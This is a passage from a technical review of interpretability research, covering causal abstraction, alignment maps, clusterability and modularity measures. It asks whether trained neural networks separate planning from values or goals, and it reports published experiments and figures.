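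Armstrong and Mindermann made the same point in an appendix, using an example from poker. Alice's opponent, Bob, can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards. He has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, with an algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, with an algorithm that estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. Anyone who reads the code can tell the two algorithms apart, provided that a variable with a name like "card estimate" means what it appears to mean.

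A trained network has no variable names, so researchers have to work out which activations, if any, serve as the estimate of winning, the score or the goal. They also need a way to test their answer.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a detailed system and a simpler one have matching causes and effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. In one of the paper's examples, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm for this computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

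Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of units in a trained network does the job of B₂. An *interchange intervention* tests this as follows.

1. Choose a *base* input, such as two circles followed by a star and a moon. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a *source* input whose second pair matches, such as a square and a triangle followed by two moons.
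3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give B₂ the value it has for the source input. Both variables are now true, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes".
4. Use activation patching to copy the suspected units' activations from the network's run on the source input into its run on the base input, and check whether its answer also changes to "yes".

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of cases in which the network and the altered algorithm give the same answer.

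The same test could apply to planning. A proposed algorithm for a maze-solving network might have a variable for the exit's location and a search that uses this location. If the network implements this algorithm, replacing its activations for the exit's location with those from another maze should send it towards the exit's location in that other maze, by a route that fits the walls of the current one.

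Networks usually mix several signals in each unit, so researchers often first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of variables. They swap one of these variables and then apply the map in reverse. In the earlier example of a layer whose activations are p + v and p − v, the map recovers the plan signal p and the value signal v. If the base input has p = 3 and v = 1, and the source input has v = 2, swapping v gives p = 3 and v = 2. Reversing the map gives activations of 5 and 1, and the network continues from there.

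A method called *distributed alignment search* trains a map until the network's answers match the algorithm's. Geiger and other colleagues used it to find the two-pair algorithm in a trained network by rotating a layer's activations, after a search among groups of individual units had failed.

### A map that does the work

Because researchers train the map to make the test succeed, the map itself might supply the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is as bad as it could be. With no limit on the map, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

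- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can calculate any variable of any algorithm from them. If some activations lead to each output, the map can also put the network into a state that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

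The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second if their weights are random and we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. The fourth excludes an algorithm that needs more successive steps than the network has layers, so a long search wouldn't fit a shallow network. But a network that had only memorized good chess moves could still count as implementing a short search with a separate evaluation.

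The maps in the proof are extremely complicated, but Geiger and colleagues give a small circuit in which a simple map has the same effect. The circuit's first intermediate variable, D₁, records whether the first pair of objects matches. The second, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. D₁ therefore has no influence on the output, like a value head that the policy head never uses.

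We can still translate this circuit into the two-step algorithm. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. B₂ then correctly records whether the second pair matches. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so D₁ is true, D₂ is false and the answer is "no". In the two-step algorithm, changing B₁ to false leaves both variables false, so the answer becomes "yes". To make the same change in the circuit, we have to set D₁ to false and D₂ to true. The output changes as predicted, but only because the translation has overwritten D₂, which holds the answer.

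Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation lets an experimenter control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such implementation explains how a system works. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already pointed out decades ago that physical systems implement far too many computations under loose definitions of implementation. Later definitions, meant to prevent this, required causes and effects to match. The 2025 theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if any translation is allowed.

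### Perfect scores on untrained models

Such maps could exist without anyone being able to find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some using Pythia, a family of small language models. Each test sentence names two people, and one of them later gives something to the other. If Kristi gives Juana a mango, the model should end the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

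Using a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. They could also fit the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, although neither had learned the task. Their theorem assumes a network that performs the task correctly, so the practical problem extends beyond what they proved.

The two-pair task gave similar results. In a small trained network, linear maps fitted the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant information. Non-linear maps fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so they showed no such location. They still scored over 80% on random versions of this network. They failed with one algorithm, which only copies the first object into a variable, and stayed at about 50%. Further experiments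 suggested that the map was too small.

### Many readings of a nine-unit network

Limiting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

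They first searched for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with their activations. They then took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm, so the interventions could not show which algorithm the network used or which units implemented it.

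The number of circuits probably overstates the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to ordinary groups of units, so an unusual mapping can't explain the result.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

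The number of rival interpretations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four. A network that has to use the same few units for many purposes probably has fewer valid interpretations. If so, planning networks that have to solve varied problems may be easier to interpret uniquely than the XOR network, although nobody can list every possible interpretation of a network of realistic size.

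Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If two explanations both let people predict and control a network, it may not matter which is true. That view is reasonable for retargeting, but two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input can give different predictions on new ones, and someone who edits a system's goal needs to know what it will do in untested situations.

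### Which maps to allow

The usual way to avoid a trivial result is to allow only linear maps, partly because later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly. Pythia's training gives some support for this restriction. The largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn the naming task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly from the start, when the weights were random. Simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect fit later in training. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to a perfect fit only at the end.

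So a simple map succeeded only after training had produced something for it to find. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps and to ask how simple a map can be and still work. Separability then becomes a matter of degree. Sutter and colleagues shared the intuition that simple maps are preferable but could not justify it formally. They also noticed that the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

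Geiger and colleagues would judge a map by whether it works on new kinds of input, a test that is hard for flexible maps to pass. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. The equivalent test for a goal would be to fit the map using some destinations and test it on others.

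*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for relying on linearity alone by proving that a linear map can also create the appearance of a mechanism. The result applies when one direction in a layer separates the inputs into two groups and another changes the output. If the groups are compact and far enough apart, a linear map can join the two directions even though the network never uses the first to control the second. A similar theorem, with stricter conditions, holds for rotations.

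Their example is the theory that a language model uses a singular verb for "the man" and a plural verb for "the woman", which no competent model does. Suppose a layer contains a number g for gender, which is −2 for the man and 2 for the woman and has no effect on the verb. It also contains a number n, which makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both. An alignment map can use the sum g + n and the difference g − n as its two variables. For the man, the sum is −3 and the difference is −1. For the woman, the sum is 1. If we give the man's sentence the woman's sum and keep its own difference, we get g = 0 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural, as the false theory predicts.

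The same thing happened with a theory that researchers had taken seriously, that a language model might add as people do, by carrying a one from the units to the tens. If a model adds 27 and 64 this way, replacing its "carry" variable with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released in 2024, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map appeared to find one.

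However, when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, and such changes have nothing to do with carrying. As they acknowledge, backup components might have hidden some of the damage from the removal, so the small drop doesn't by itself show that the model wasn't using those dimensions to add. The geometry also suggested that it wasn't, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a real grammatical rule, the two directions lined up.

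Researchers could misread a chess network in the same way. The network may have one direction that distinguishes good positions from bad ones and another that changes its move. A linear map that joined them would make the network's assessment of the position appear to control its move. To rule this out, an experimenter would also have to show that the network's ordinary moves depend on the assessment.

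### Fixing the parts in advance

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied what stays the same when a network is described in different ways. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* starts with a representation already divided into blocks, each standing for one concept. They proved that researchers can recode the contents of each block in any reversible way, and reorder the variables, without changing what an intervention on a whole block means. Any recoding that mixes the blocks invalidates at least one possible interpretation, although a particular interpretation may survive.

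Their smallest example has two variables that are each 0 or 1. Suppose we keep the second but replace the first with a new variable that is 1 when the two originals differ. In the original description, an experimenter can set the first variable to 0 and ignore the second. In the new description, the same operation copies the second variable into the first, so the experimenter can no longer change one part by fixing it at a value. If one block holds the goal and another holds the plan, the boundary between them matters, not how each block encodes its contents. The theorem takes that boundary as given and provides no way to find it.

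*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share an algorithm, without naming the parts of either. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then check whether linear comparisons of activations can tell the two families of variants apart. A score near 1 means the comparisons can't distinguish them. The 600 networks they tested detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, each using one of six known methods. Four of the methods sort the numbers and two count them. Networks with the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

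Researchers could use this approach to check whether a trained network resembles networks built with a separate planner and goal, but it still assumes that linear comparisons are the right ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly suggests asking whether different methods find equivalent variables, rather than whether any method finds the true ones. That question is easier to answer, but several methods could agree because they share a mistaken assumption. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, asks researchers to state such assumptions. Activation patching assumes, among other things, that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one.

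### The question that remains well posed

Whether a network divides into a planner and values is not a well-posed question without further specification. Every reward function fits if behaviour is the only evidence, and almost any network contains almost any planner if any translation of the activations is allowed.

The question has a definite answer if researchers first specify an algorithm with a variable for the goal or score, the kinds of map they will allow between the algorithm and the network, and the situations they care about. They can then test whether changing that variable changes the network's choices as the algorithm predicts, including for goals and situations not used to fit the map. They also have to check that the network's ordinary choices depend on the variable, since a parasite feature could pass the first test. The answer depends on these specifications and can still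 be "no".

More than one division may still pass, and some of the differences between them are only in labelling. Reversing the sign of a direction is a linear operation, so researchers limited to linear maps can't distinguish a network that seeks high scores from one that avoids high penalties. This doesn't matter for editing the network, because both descriptions predict the same result from every edit. But learning what the system likes requires choosing between them, which takes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

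## Do trained networks fall into modules by their wiring?

In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables in a network. They can also start from the network, by grouping its units according to how strongly they are connected and then testing what each group does. This requires no alignment map or guess about the algorithm. Trained networks are often somewhat more clustered than expected by chance, but their clusters are still heavily connected to one another, and a cluster does not necessarily have a distinct function.

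### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define *clusterability* as how well a network divides into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. They treat the network as a graph in which units are nodes and connections between adjacent layers are edges, each weighted by the connection's absolute value. The measure is calculated from the trained weights alone, without data or activations.

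They score a division by its *normalized cut*, or n-cut. For each group, they divide the total weight of the edges that leave it by the group's volume, which is the sum of the edge weights at each of its units. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions, so a low score means a clean division.

Suppose four units form a chain A–B–C–D whose edges have weights 9, 1 and 9. The edge weights add up to 9 at A and D, and 10 at B and C. Splitting the chain into {A, B} and {C, D} cuts only the middle edge, and each group has a volume of 19, so the score is 1/19 + 1/19 = 2/19, or about 0.11. Splitting it into {A, C} and {B, D} cuts all three edges, so the score is 19/19 + 19/19 = 2, the worst possible for two groups. Dividing by volume discourages trivial cuts, such as separating a unit attached by one weak edge. That cut would remove little weight, but the unit, as a group of its own, would add 1 to the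 score because all of its weight leads outside the group.

A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called *spectral clustering*. It gives each unit coordinates that place strongly connected units close together, then groups nearby units. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that subtracts from each unit's value the weighted average of its neighbours' values. For the chain, one eigenvector assigns the same value to every unit, so it can't separate them. The next assigns 1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1 to A, B, C and D. At B, for example, the neighbours' weighted average is (9 × 1 + 1 × −0.9)/10 = 0.81. Subtracting this from B's value of 0.9 leaves 0.09, a tenth of that value. The same ratio holds at every unit, as an eigenvector requires. These values group A with B and C with D.

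Almost any network with uneven weights can be split into groups with relatively little weight between them, so a low score doesn't by itself show that training organized the network. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but changes their positions, and scored the result the same way.

### Somewhat more clustered than chance

Filan and colleagues' main experiments used multi-layer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units each, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After ordinary training, they *pruned* each network by gradually setting 90% of its weights to zero. They trained some networks with *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step.

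They divided each network into 12 clusters, so 12 was the worst possible score. Networks with random starting weights scored between 10.2 and 10.4. The following averages are for five digit networks in each condition, with 50 shuffled copies of each network.

| Training | Trained networks | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Dropout, before pruning | 9.97 | 10.30 |
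| No dropout, after pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout, after pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |

Each of these networks scored lower than all of its shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the scores most, but it also lowered the shuffled copies' scores, since a sparse network is easier to cut. Dropout tripled the gap between the pruned networks and their copies, from 0.30 to 0.90. Some other common training choices had the opposite effect. For example, networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights were much less clusterable than their shuffled copies.

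Suppose you pick a cluster at random, then pick one of its connections with probability proportional to its weight. The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the chance that this connection leads out of the cluster. For the pruned networks trained with dropout it is 70%, compared with 77% for their shuffled copies and about 86% for untrained networks. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, used four clusters and described its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", though less so than random ones. That description also fits the later results.

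When Filan and colleagues looked for two clusters instead of 12, none of 40 pruned networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. This is weak evidence about whether a planner and a set of values form two separate parts, because the best way to divide a layered network in two by its wiring is probably between its early and late layers, whatever the layers do.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when a task has parts that a network can compute independently. To test this, they made "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two narrow pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belong to the same class and the network has to name it. In the other, the classes are random and the network has to give the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. The second version favors networks that process the halves separately and then combine the results.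 After pruning, the digit networks trained on the second version scored 0.72 below their shuffled copies, while those trained on the first scored only 0.11 below. But with clothing pictures, the gaps were 0.41 for the second version and 0.35 for the first, and the networks trained on the second version had slightly worse absolute scores.

Other experiments suggest that clusters need not specialize in different subtasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, where the task for the pictures was to count the lines. If different regions had handled the two kinds of image, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone. Instead they scored 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Networks that had memorized random labels for 3,000 images of pure noise scored 8.75, about as low as networks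 trained on clothing, and every one trained without dropout was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Noise has no natural subtasks, so a network can become clusterable without dividing a task into meaningful parts. Networks trained on 60,000 noise images, too many for them to memorize, were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, so learning something did seem to matter.

Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, so each node of the graph was a filter's whole output instead of a single unit. Each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. The difference was about 7% of the score in ResNet-18 but about 1% in ResNet-34 and Inception-V3. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest score, 2.91,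 which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffled copies kept that architecture and scored 2.94. But after pruning, none of the small convolutional networks trained on images of digits or clothing was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

### Two halves with a narrow channel

Even much stronger clusters can share functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a recurrent network from two groups of 100 units and gave each group an image of a different digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore recognize its own digit and pass on only whether it was odd or even, which takes a single bit. Shannon's chess program has a similarly narrow channel, because its scoring routine returns one number to the search.

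Béna and Goodman controlled the wiring through p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that they allowed. For this network, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 when the groups are fully connected and 0.5 when they are separate. If 18% of the connections are present, Q is about 0.35, or 70% of the maximum.

They measured specialization by retraining a small output layer to read each digit from each group, finding which weights mattered for each digit, and checking how much a group's activity depended on each digit. At a Q of 0.35, none of the measures showed more than slight specialization. Two of them started to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections remaining. A network can thus have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. The groups shared the work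 of recognizing digits when they had enough connections to do so, even though this wasn't necessary.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tried groups of 25 units and again found only weak specialization at a Q above 0.4. Groups specialized more when units or connections were scarce, and less when the two digits tended to match. They also specialized less when both groups received both digits. In that case, they divided the work mainly when each group was too small to recognize both digits.

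These conditions are unfavourable for a split between search and evaluation. Both would take the same chessboard as input and depend on many of the same facts, such as which pieces are under attack. A large network would also have many more units than it needs. If the results carry over from these toy networks, a chess network's wiring would be a poor guide to whether it separates search from evaluation.

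### Similar causes, different effects

Researchers can instead cluster units by their function. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that the resulting clusters depend on whether function means what activates a unit or what the unit's activity changes. For example, two units in a chess network might both respond to an exposed king, while one influences only the policy head and the other only the value head. Clustering by what activates them would group these units together, but clustering by what they change would separate them.

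Lange and colleagues compared both approaches in 249 small networks trained to classify digits. Four "upstream" measures were based on how similarly two units responded to the inputs, and four "downstream" measures on how changes in the units affected the network's output or error. The upstream measures largely produced the same groups of units as each other, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groups had little in common.

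Someone looking for an evaluator needs to know what a unit's activity affects, which makes the downstream measures more useful. But untrained networks already showed much of the agreement among those measures, so that agreement is weak evidence of anything the networks learned.

In the same experiments, Lange and colleagues found that dropout greatly increased their modularity score, though they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. The score rose because dropout made the units within a cluster behave almost like copies of one another. Such a cluster provides a backup rather than a division of labour. The same effect may explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable.

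### Masks on individual weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue against defining modules as groups of units. Two computations can pass through the same unit but use different weights, in which case the unit only carries signals for both.

Their method takes a trained network and, without training its weights further, learns whether to keep each one or set it to zero. It learns this using examples from only one part of the task and a penalty for keeping weights. The resulting *mask* picks out the weights needed for that part. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest, which shows whether other abilities depend on them.

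In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly specialized. In another experiment, networks received four numbers and had to add the first pair and the second pair, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned a separate addition routine for each pair, although one routine could have served both. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second pair at 100%. Removing the weights for the second pair had the reverse effect.

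Two copies of the same operation can show a double dissociation, so a double dissociation can show that two abilities depend on different weights without showing that they are different kinds of computation. For example, a planning network might use separate weights for two sets of situations, and each set of weights might contain its own mixture of search and evaluation.

The result is also relevant to Wentworth's idea of one general search that a system calls for many purposes. Csordás and colleagues found that weight sharing depended more on whether two computations used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar. They suggest that it is hard for standard networks to learn to send data from different places to a common module. Similarly, in an LSTM and a transformer that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions, masks trained on some combinations of commands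 removed weights that the networks needed for other combinations governed by the same rules. This is evidence against reuse in small networks from 2020, none of which had to plan.

Training a mask can itself create an ability, a weakness that masks share with flexible alignment maps. Béna and Goodman note that masks can find subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random weights. They checked that their own masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

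### Training for modularity

Ordinary training produces weak clusters, but researchers can strengthen them. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, then strengthened connections between units with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, networks that recognize digits had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, where lower values mean more separate clusters, and they were no less accurate. The tags had nothing to do with the task, so the clusters need not match parts of the task. A different method, which rewarded clusterability throughout training, lowered the n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51 but also reduced their test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

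Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure, the share of a layer's squared weight that falls within clusters. In an ordinary image classifier divided into two clusters, the share was 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. They then fixed the clusters in advance and trained networks to keep weight inside them. A one-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic perfectly with every component completely divided into clusters. In an image classifier with four clusters, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks.

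Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text. About 30% of the ordinary model's correct predictions relied on all four clusters, compared with about 1% in the modular version. They report no overall loss of performance on the tasks they tried. But they also show that a divided layer can represent fewer functions, so performance might drop on harder tasks.

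Another approach is to force most of a model's weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that such language models perform simple tasks with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a comparable training loss. Ablating those circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand the individual roles of many of the remaining weights, far more than in ordinary models. It says that these sparse models retain "some language modeling capability", which suggests that sparsity makes them worse at modeling language. Small circuits should make it easier to find out what a sparse model computes, but its planning and its values could still share circuits.

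A task with separate parts may not be enough to produce separate modules. The recurrent networks in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* were trained to remember two independent things, but their units responded to mixtures of both unless training also penalized the information shared between two groups of units. With the penalty, the groups specialized in function before they separated in wiring, so examining only the wiring partway through training would have missed the division.

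### Modules in networks that choose actions

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, looked for modules in agents that move around small grids. The agents had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, or fetch the correct one of two keys. The paper builds on a method from *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023). That method gives each unit a position in space, penalizes long connections more than short ones, and swaps units during training to shorten the connections.

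The networks developed a module for each axis of movement. To test the modules, Soligo and colleagues disabled them by replacing their weights with large negative numbers. Disabling a single module reduced up-and-down moves by 95% in one network and forward-and-backward moves by 83% in another. When modules first emerged, the agents' average success rate was lower than without the penalty, by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% in a three-dimensional version and 0.8% in the key task.

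Each of these modules controls movement along one axis and presumably contains whatever preferences govern that movement. No separate module formed for the goal. In the key task, the input that specified which key to fetch fed both movement modules, however strong the penalty was. Soligo and colleagues did not apply the penalty to the separate network that produced the agents' explicit value estimates during training.

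None of these studies tested whether any cluster is a planner or an evaluator. Most of the networks classify images or do arithmetic, and an agent in a four-by-four grid can probably manage with fixed reactions. A proper test would need a network known to plan. If two clusters in such a network showed a double dissociation between looking ahead and ranking outcomes, they would be good candidates for a planner and a set of values. Even if no clusters passed, planning and values might still separate in rotated activations, as two tasks partly did in the study by Saha and colleagues.

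## Can separability be measured by degree?

Researchers can measure how separable two functions of a network are, but the result depends on how freely they may transform the activations first. One recent index works well for pairs of tasks that a network performs side by side, but poorly for search and evaluation. A chess engine with a fully replaceable evaluation function would score zero, because its search can't choose a move without the evaluation.

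### Units, rotations and slanted axes

In the earlier example, the two units in a layer had activations s + v and s − v, where s is the plan (search) signal and v is the value (evaluation) signal. Zeroing either unit corrupts both signals, so they look inseparable at the level of individual units.

The activations define a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. Changing s moves the point along one diagonal, and changing v moves it along the other. The diagonals are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with the diagonals. The new coordinates are √2s and √2v. An experimenter can set either coordinate to zero and rotate the axes back without changing the other variable.

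Rotating the axes doesn't always separate s and v. Suppose two units have activations s + v and v, and later layers recover s by subtracting the second from the first. On a plot of the two activations, changing s moves the point horizontally and changing v moves it diagonally. Rotating the axes can't change the 45-degree angle between these directions. Zeroing the first unit destroys s and leaves v intact, but zeroing the second destroys v and leaves later layers with s + v instead of s. No other pair of perpendicular axes lets the experimenter remove each quantity without affecting the other. If the experimenter can also slant and stretch the axes, s and v can themselves be the coordinates, and zeroing one leaves the other unchanged.

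Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels of modularity:

- *Unit-level*: the two functions depend on different units.
- *Orthogonal*: they depend on different subspaces after a rotation.
- *Linear*: they depend on different subspaces after a reversible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

The levels are nested because sorting units into groups is a simple kind of rotation, and every rotation is a linear map. The third level limits the map's *condition number*, which is the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction divided by the smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1.

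A split at any of the three levels would let someone who knows the map edit one function and leave the other alone. The level determines how complex the map must be, which matters because with an unrestricted alignment map, one can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

### The double dissociation index

Saha and colleagues take two tasks, A and B, and train a map that divides a layer's activations into a subspace for A, a subspace for B and a *residual* containing everything else. During training, a small linear readout has to produce the right answers to task A from the first subspace alone, and another has to do the same for task B from the second. The network's own weights don't change.

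They then discard the readouts and run the original network on new trials. At every time step they apply the map, set one subspace to zero, reverse the map and let the network continue. The index compares the resulting drops in accuracy:

index = max( min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

S₁ and S₂ are the drops on each task when the experimenter removes that task's own subspace. C₁ and C₂ are the collateral drops on each task when the experimenter removes the other task's subspace. The formula uses the smaller intended drop and the larger collateral drop, so one ablation that is weak or that also damages the other task is enough to lower the score.

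One of their experiments used a standard neuroscience task in which a recurrent network receives noisy evidence about motion and about colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. Average accuracy over ten such networks was as follows.

| Intervention | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Remove the motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Remove the colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
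| Remove the residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the collateral drops are 0.026 and 0.036. The index for these averages is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

This result is better than it sounds, because the score is about three-quarters of the practical maximum. A network that guesses between two answers is still right half the time, so reducing it to guessing would lower its accuracy by only 0.37. In the networks with eleven tasks, a random direction counts as correct about a fifth of the time, so the practical maximum is closer to 0.8. Scores from different tasks are not comparable unless researchers correct for these different maximums.

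The next table adds the motion and colour networks to the two tasks described earlier, which were responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

| Level | Opposite or stronger, tanh | Opposite or stronger, softplus | Motion or colour, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.00 | 0.59 | Near 0 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 | Near 0 |
| Linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

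In the first column, the unit-level score is zero even though 30% of the units varied mainly with one of the two tasks. Removing those units impaired performance on the other task too much. A more thorough search for the best grouping of units raised the score only to 0.08. In the motion and colour networks, as in the layer with activations s + v and v, a linear map produced a split but no rotation did.

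In the softplus column, the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation scored 0.73. Every rotation is also a permitted linear map, so the best linear map should score at least as high as the best rotation. Training probably didn't find the best linear map, because the search is difficult. A low score can therefore mean either that the functions are mixed or that the search failed, so the index is more reliable as evidence for a split than as evidence against one.

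Saha and colleagues also tried an older method on the motion and colour networks, which finds the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion evidence and another for colour. The two directions accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation and were almost at right angles, which suggests a clean separation, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The subspaces that did affect accuracy needed about 15 of the layer's 256 dimensions. If researchers find one direction in a planning network that predicts how good a state is, they could wrongly assume that the network relies on it and then, when removing it has no effect, wrongly conclude that the network has no evaluation.

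### Whether the map creates the split

Flexible maps can find structure that the network doesn't use, as the work on alignment maps showed. The index has some protection against this because it depends on the network's own answers. A map that calculated the answers itself would satisfy the readouts during training, but removing its subspaces might not stop the network from performing the tasks.

As a further check, Saha and colleagues made 100 random maps for each motion and colour network. These maps stretched the space by the same factors as the trained map but in random directions. Their index averaged 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps in the same experiment. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. In the networks with eleven tasks, the method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share their main computation, with best scores of 0.052 in softplus networks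 and 0.002 in tanh networks.

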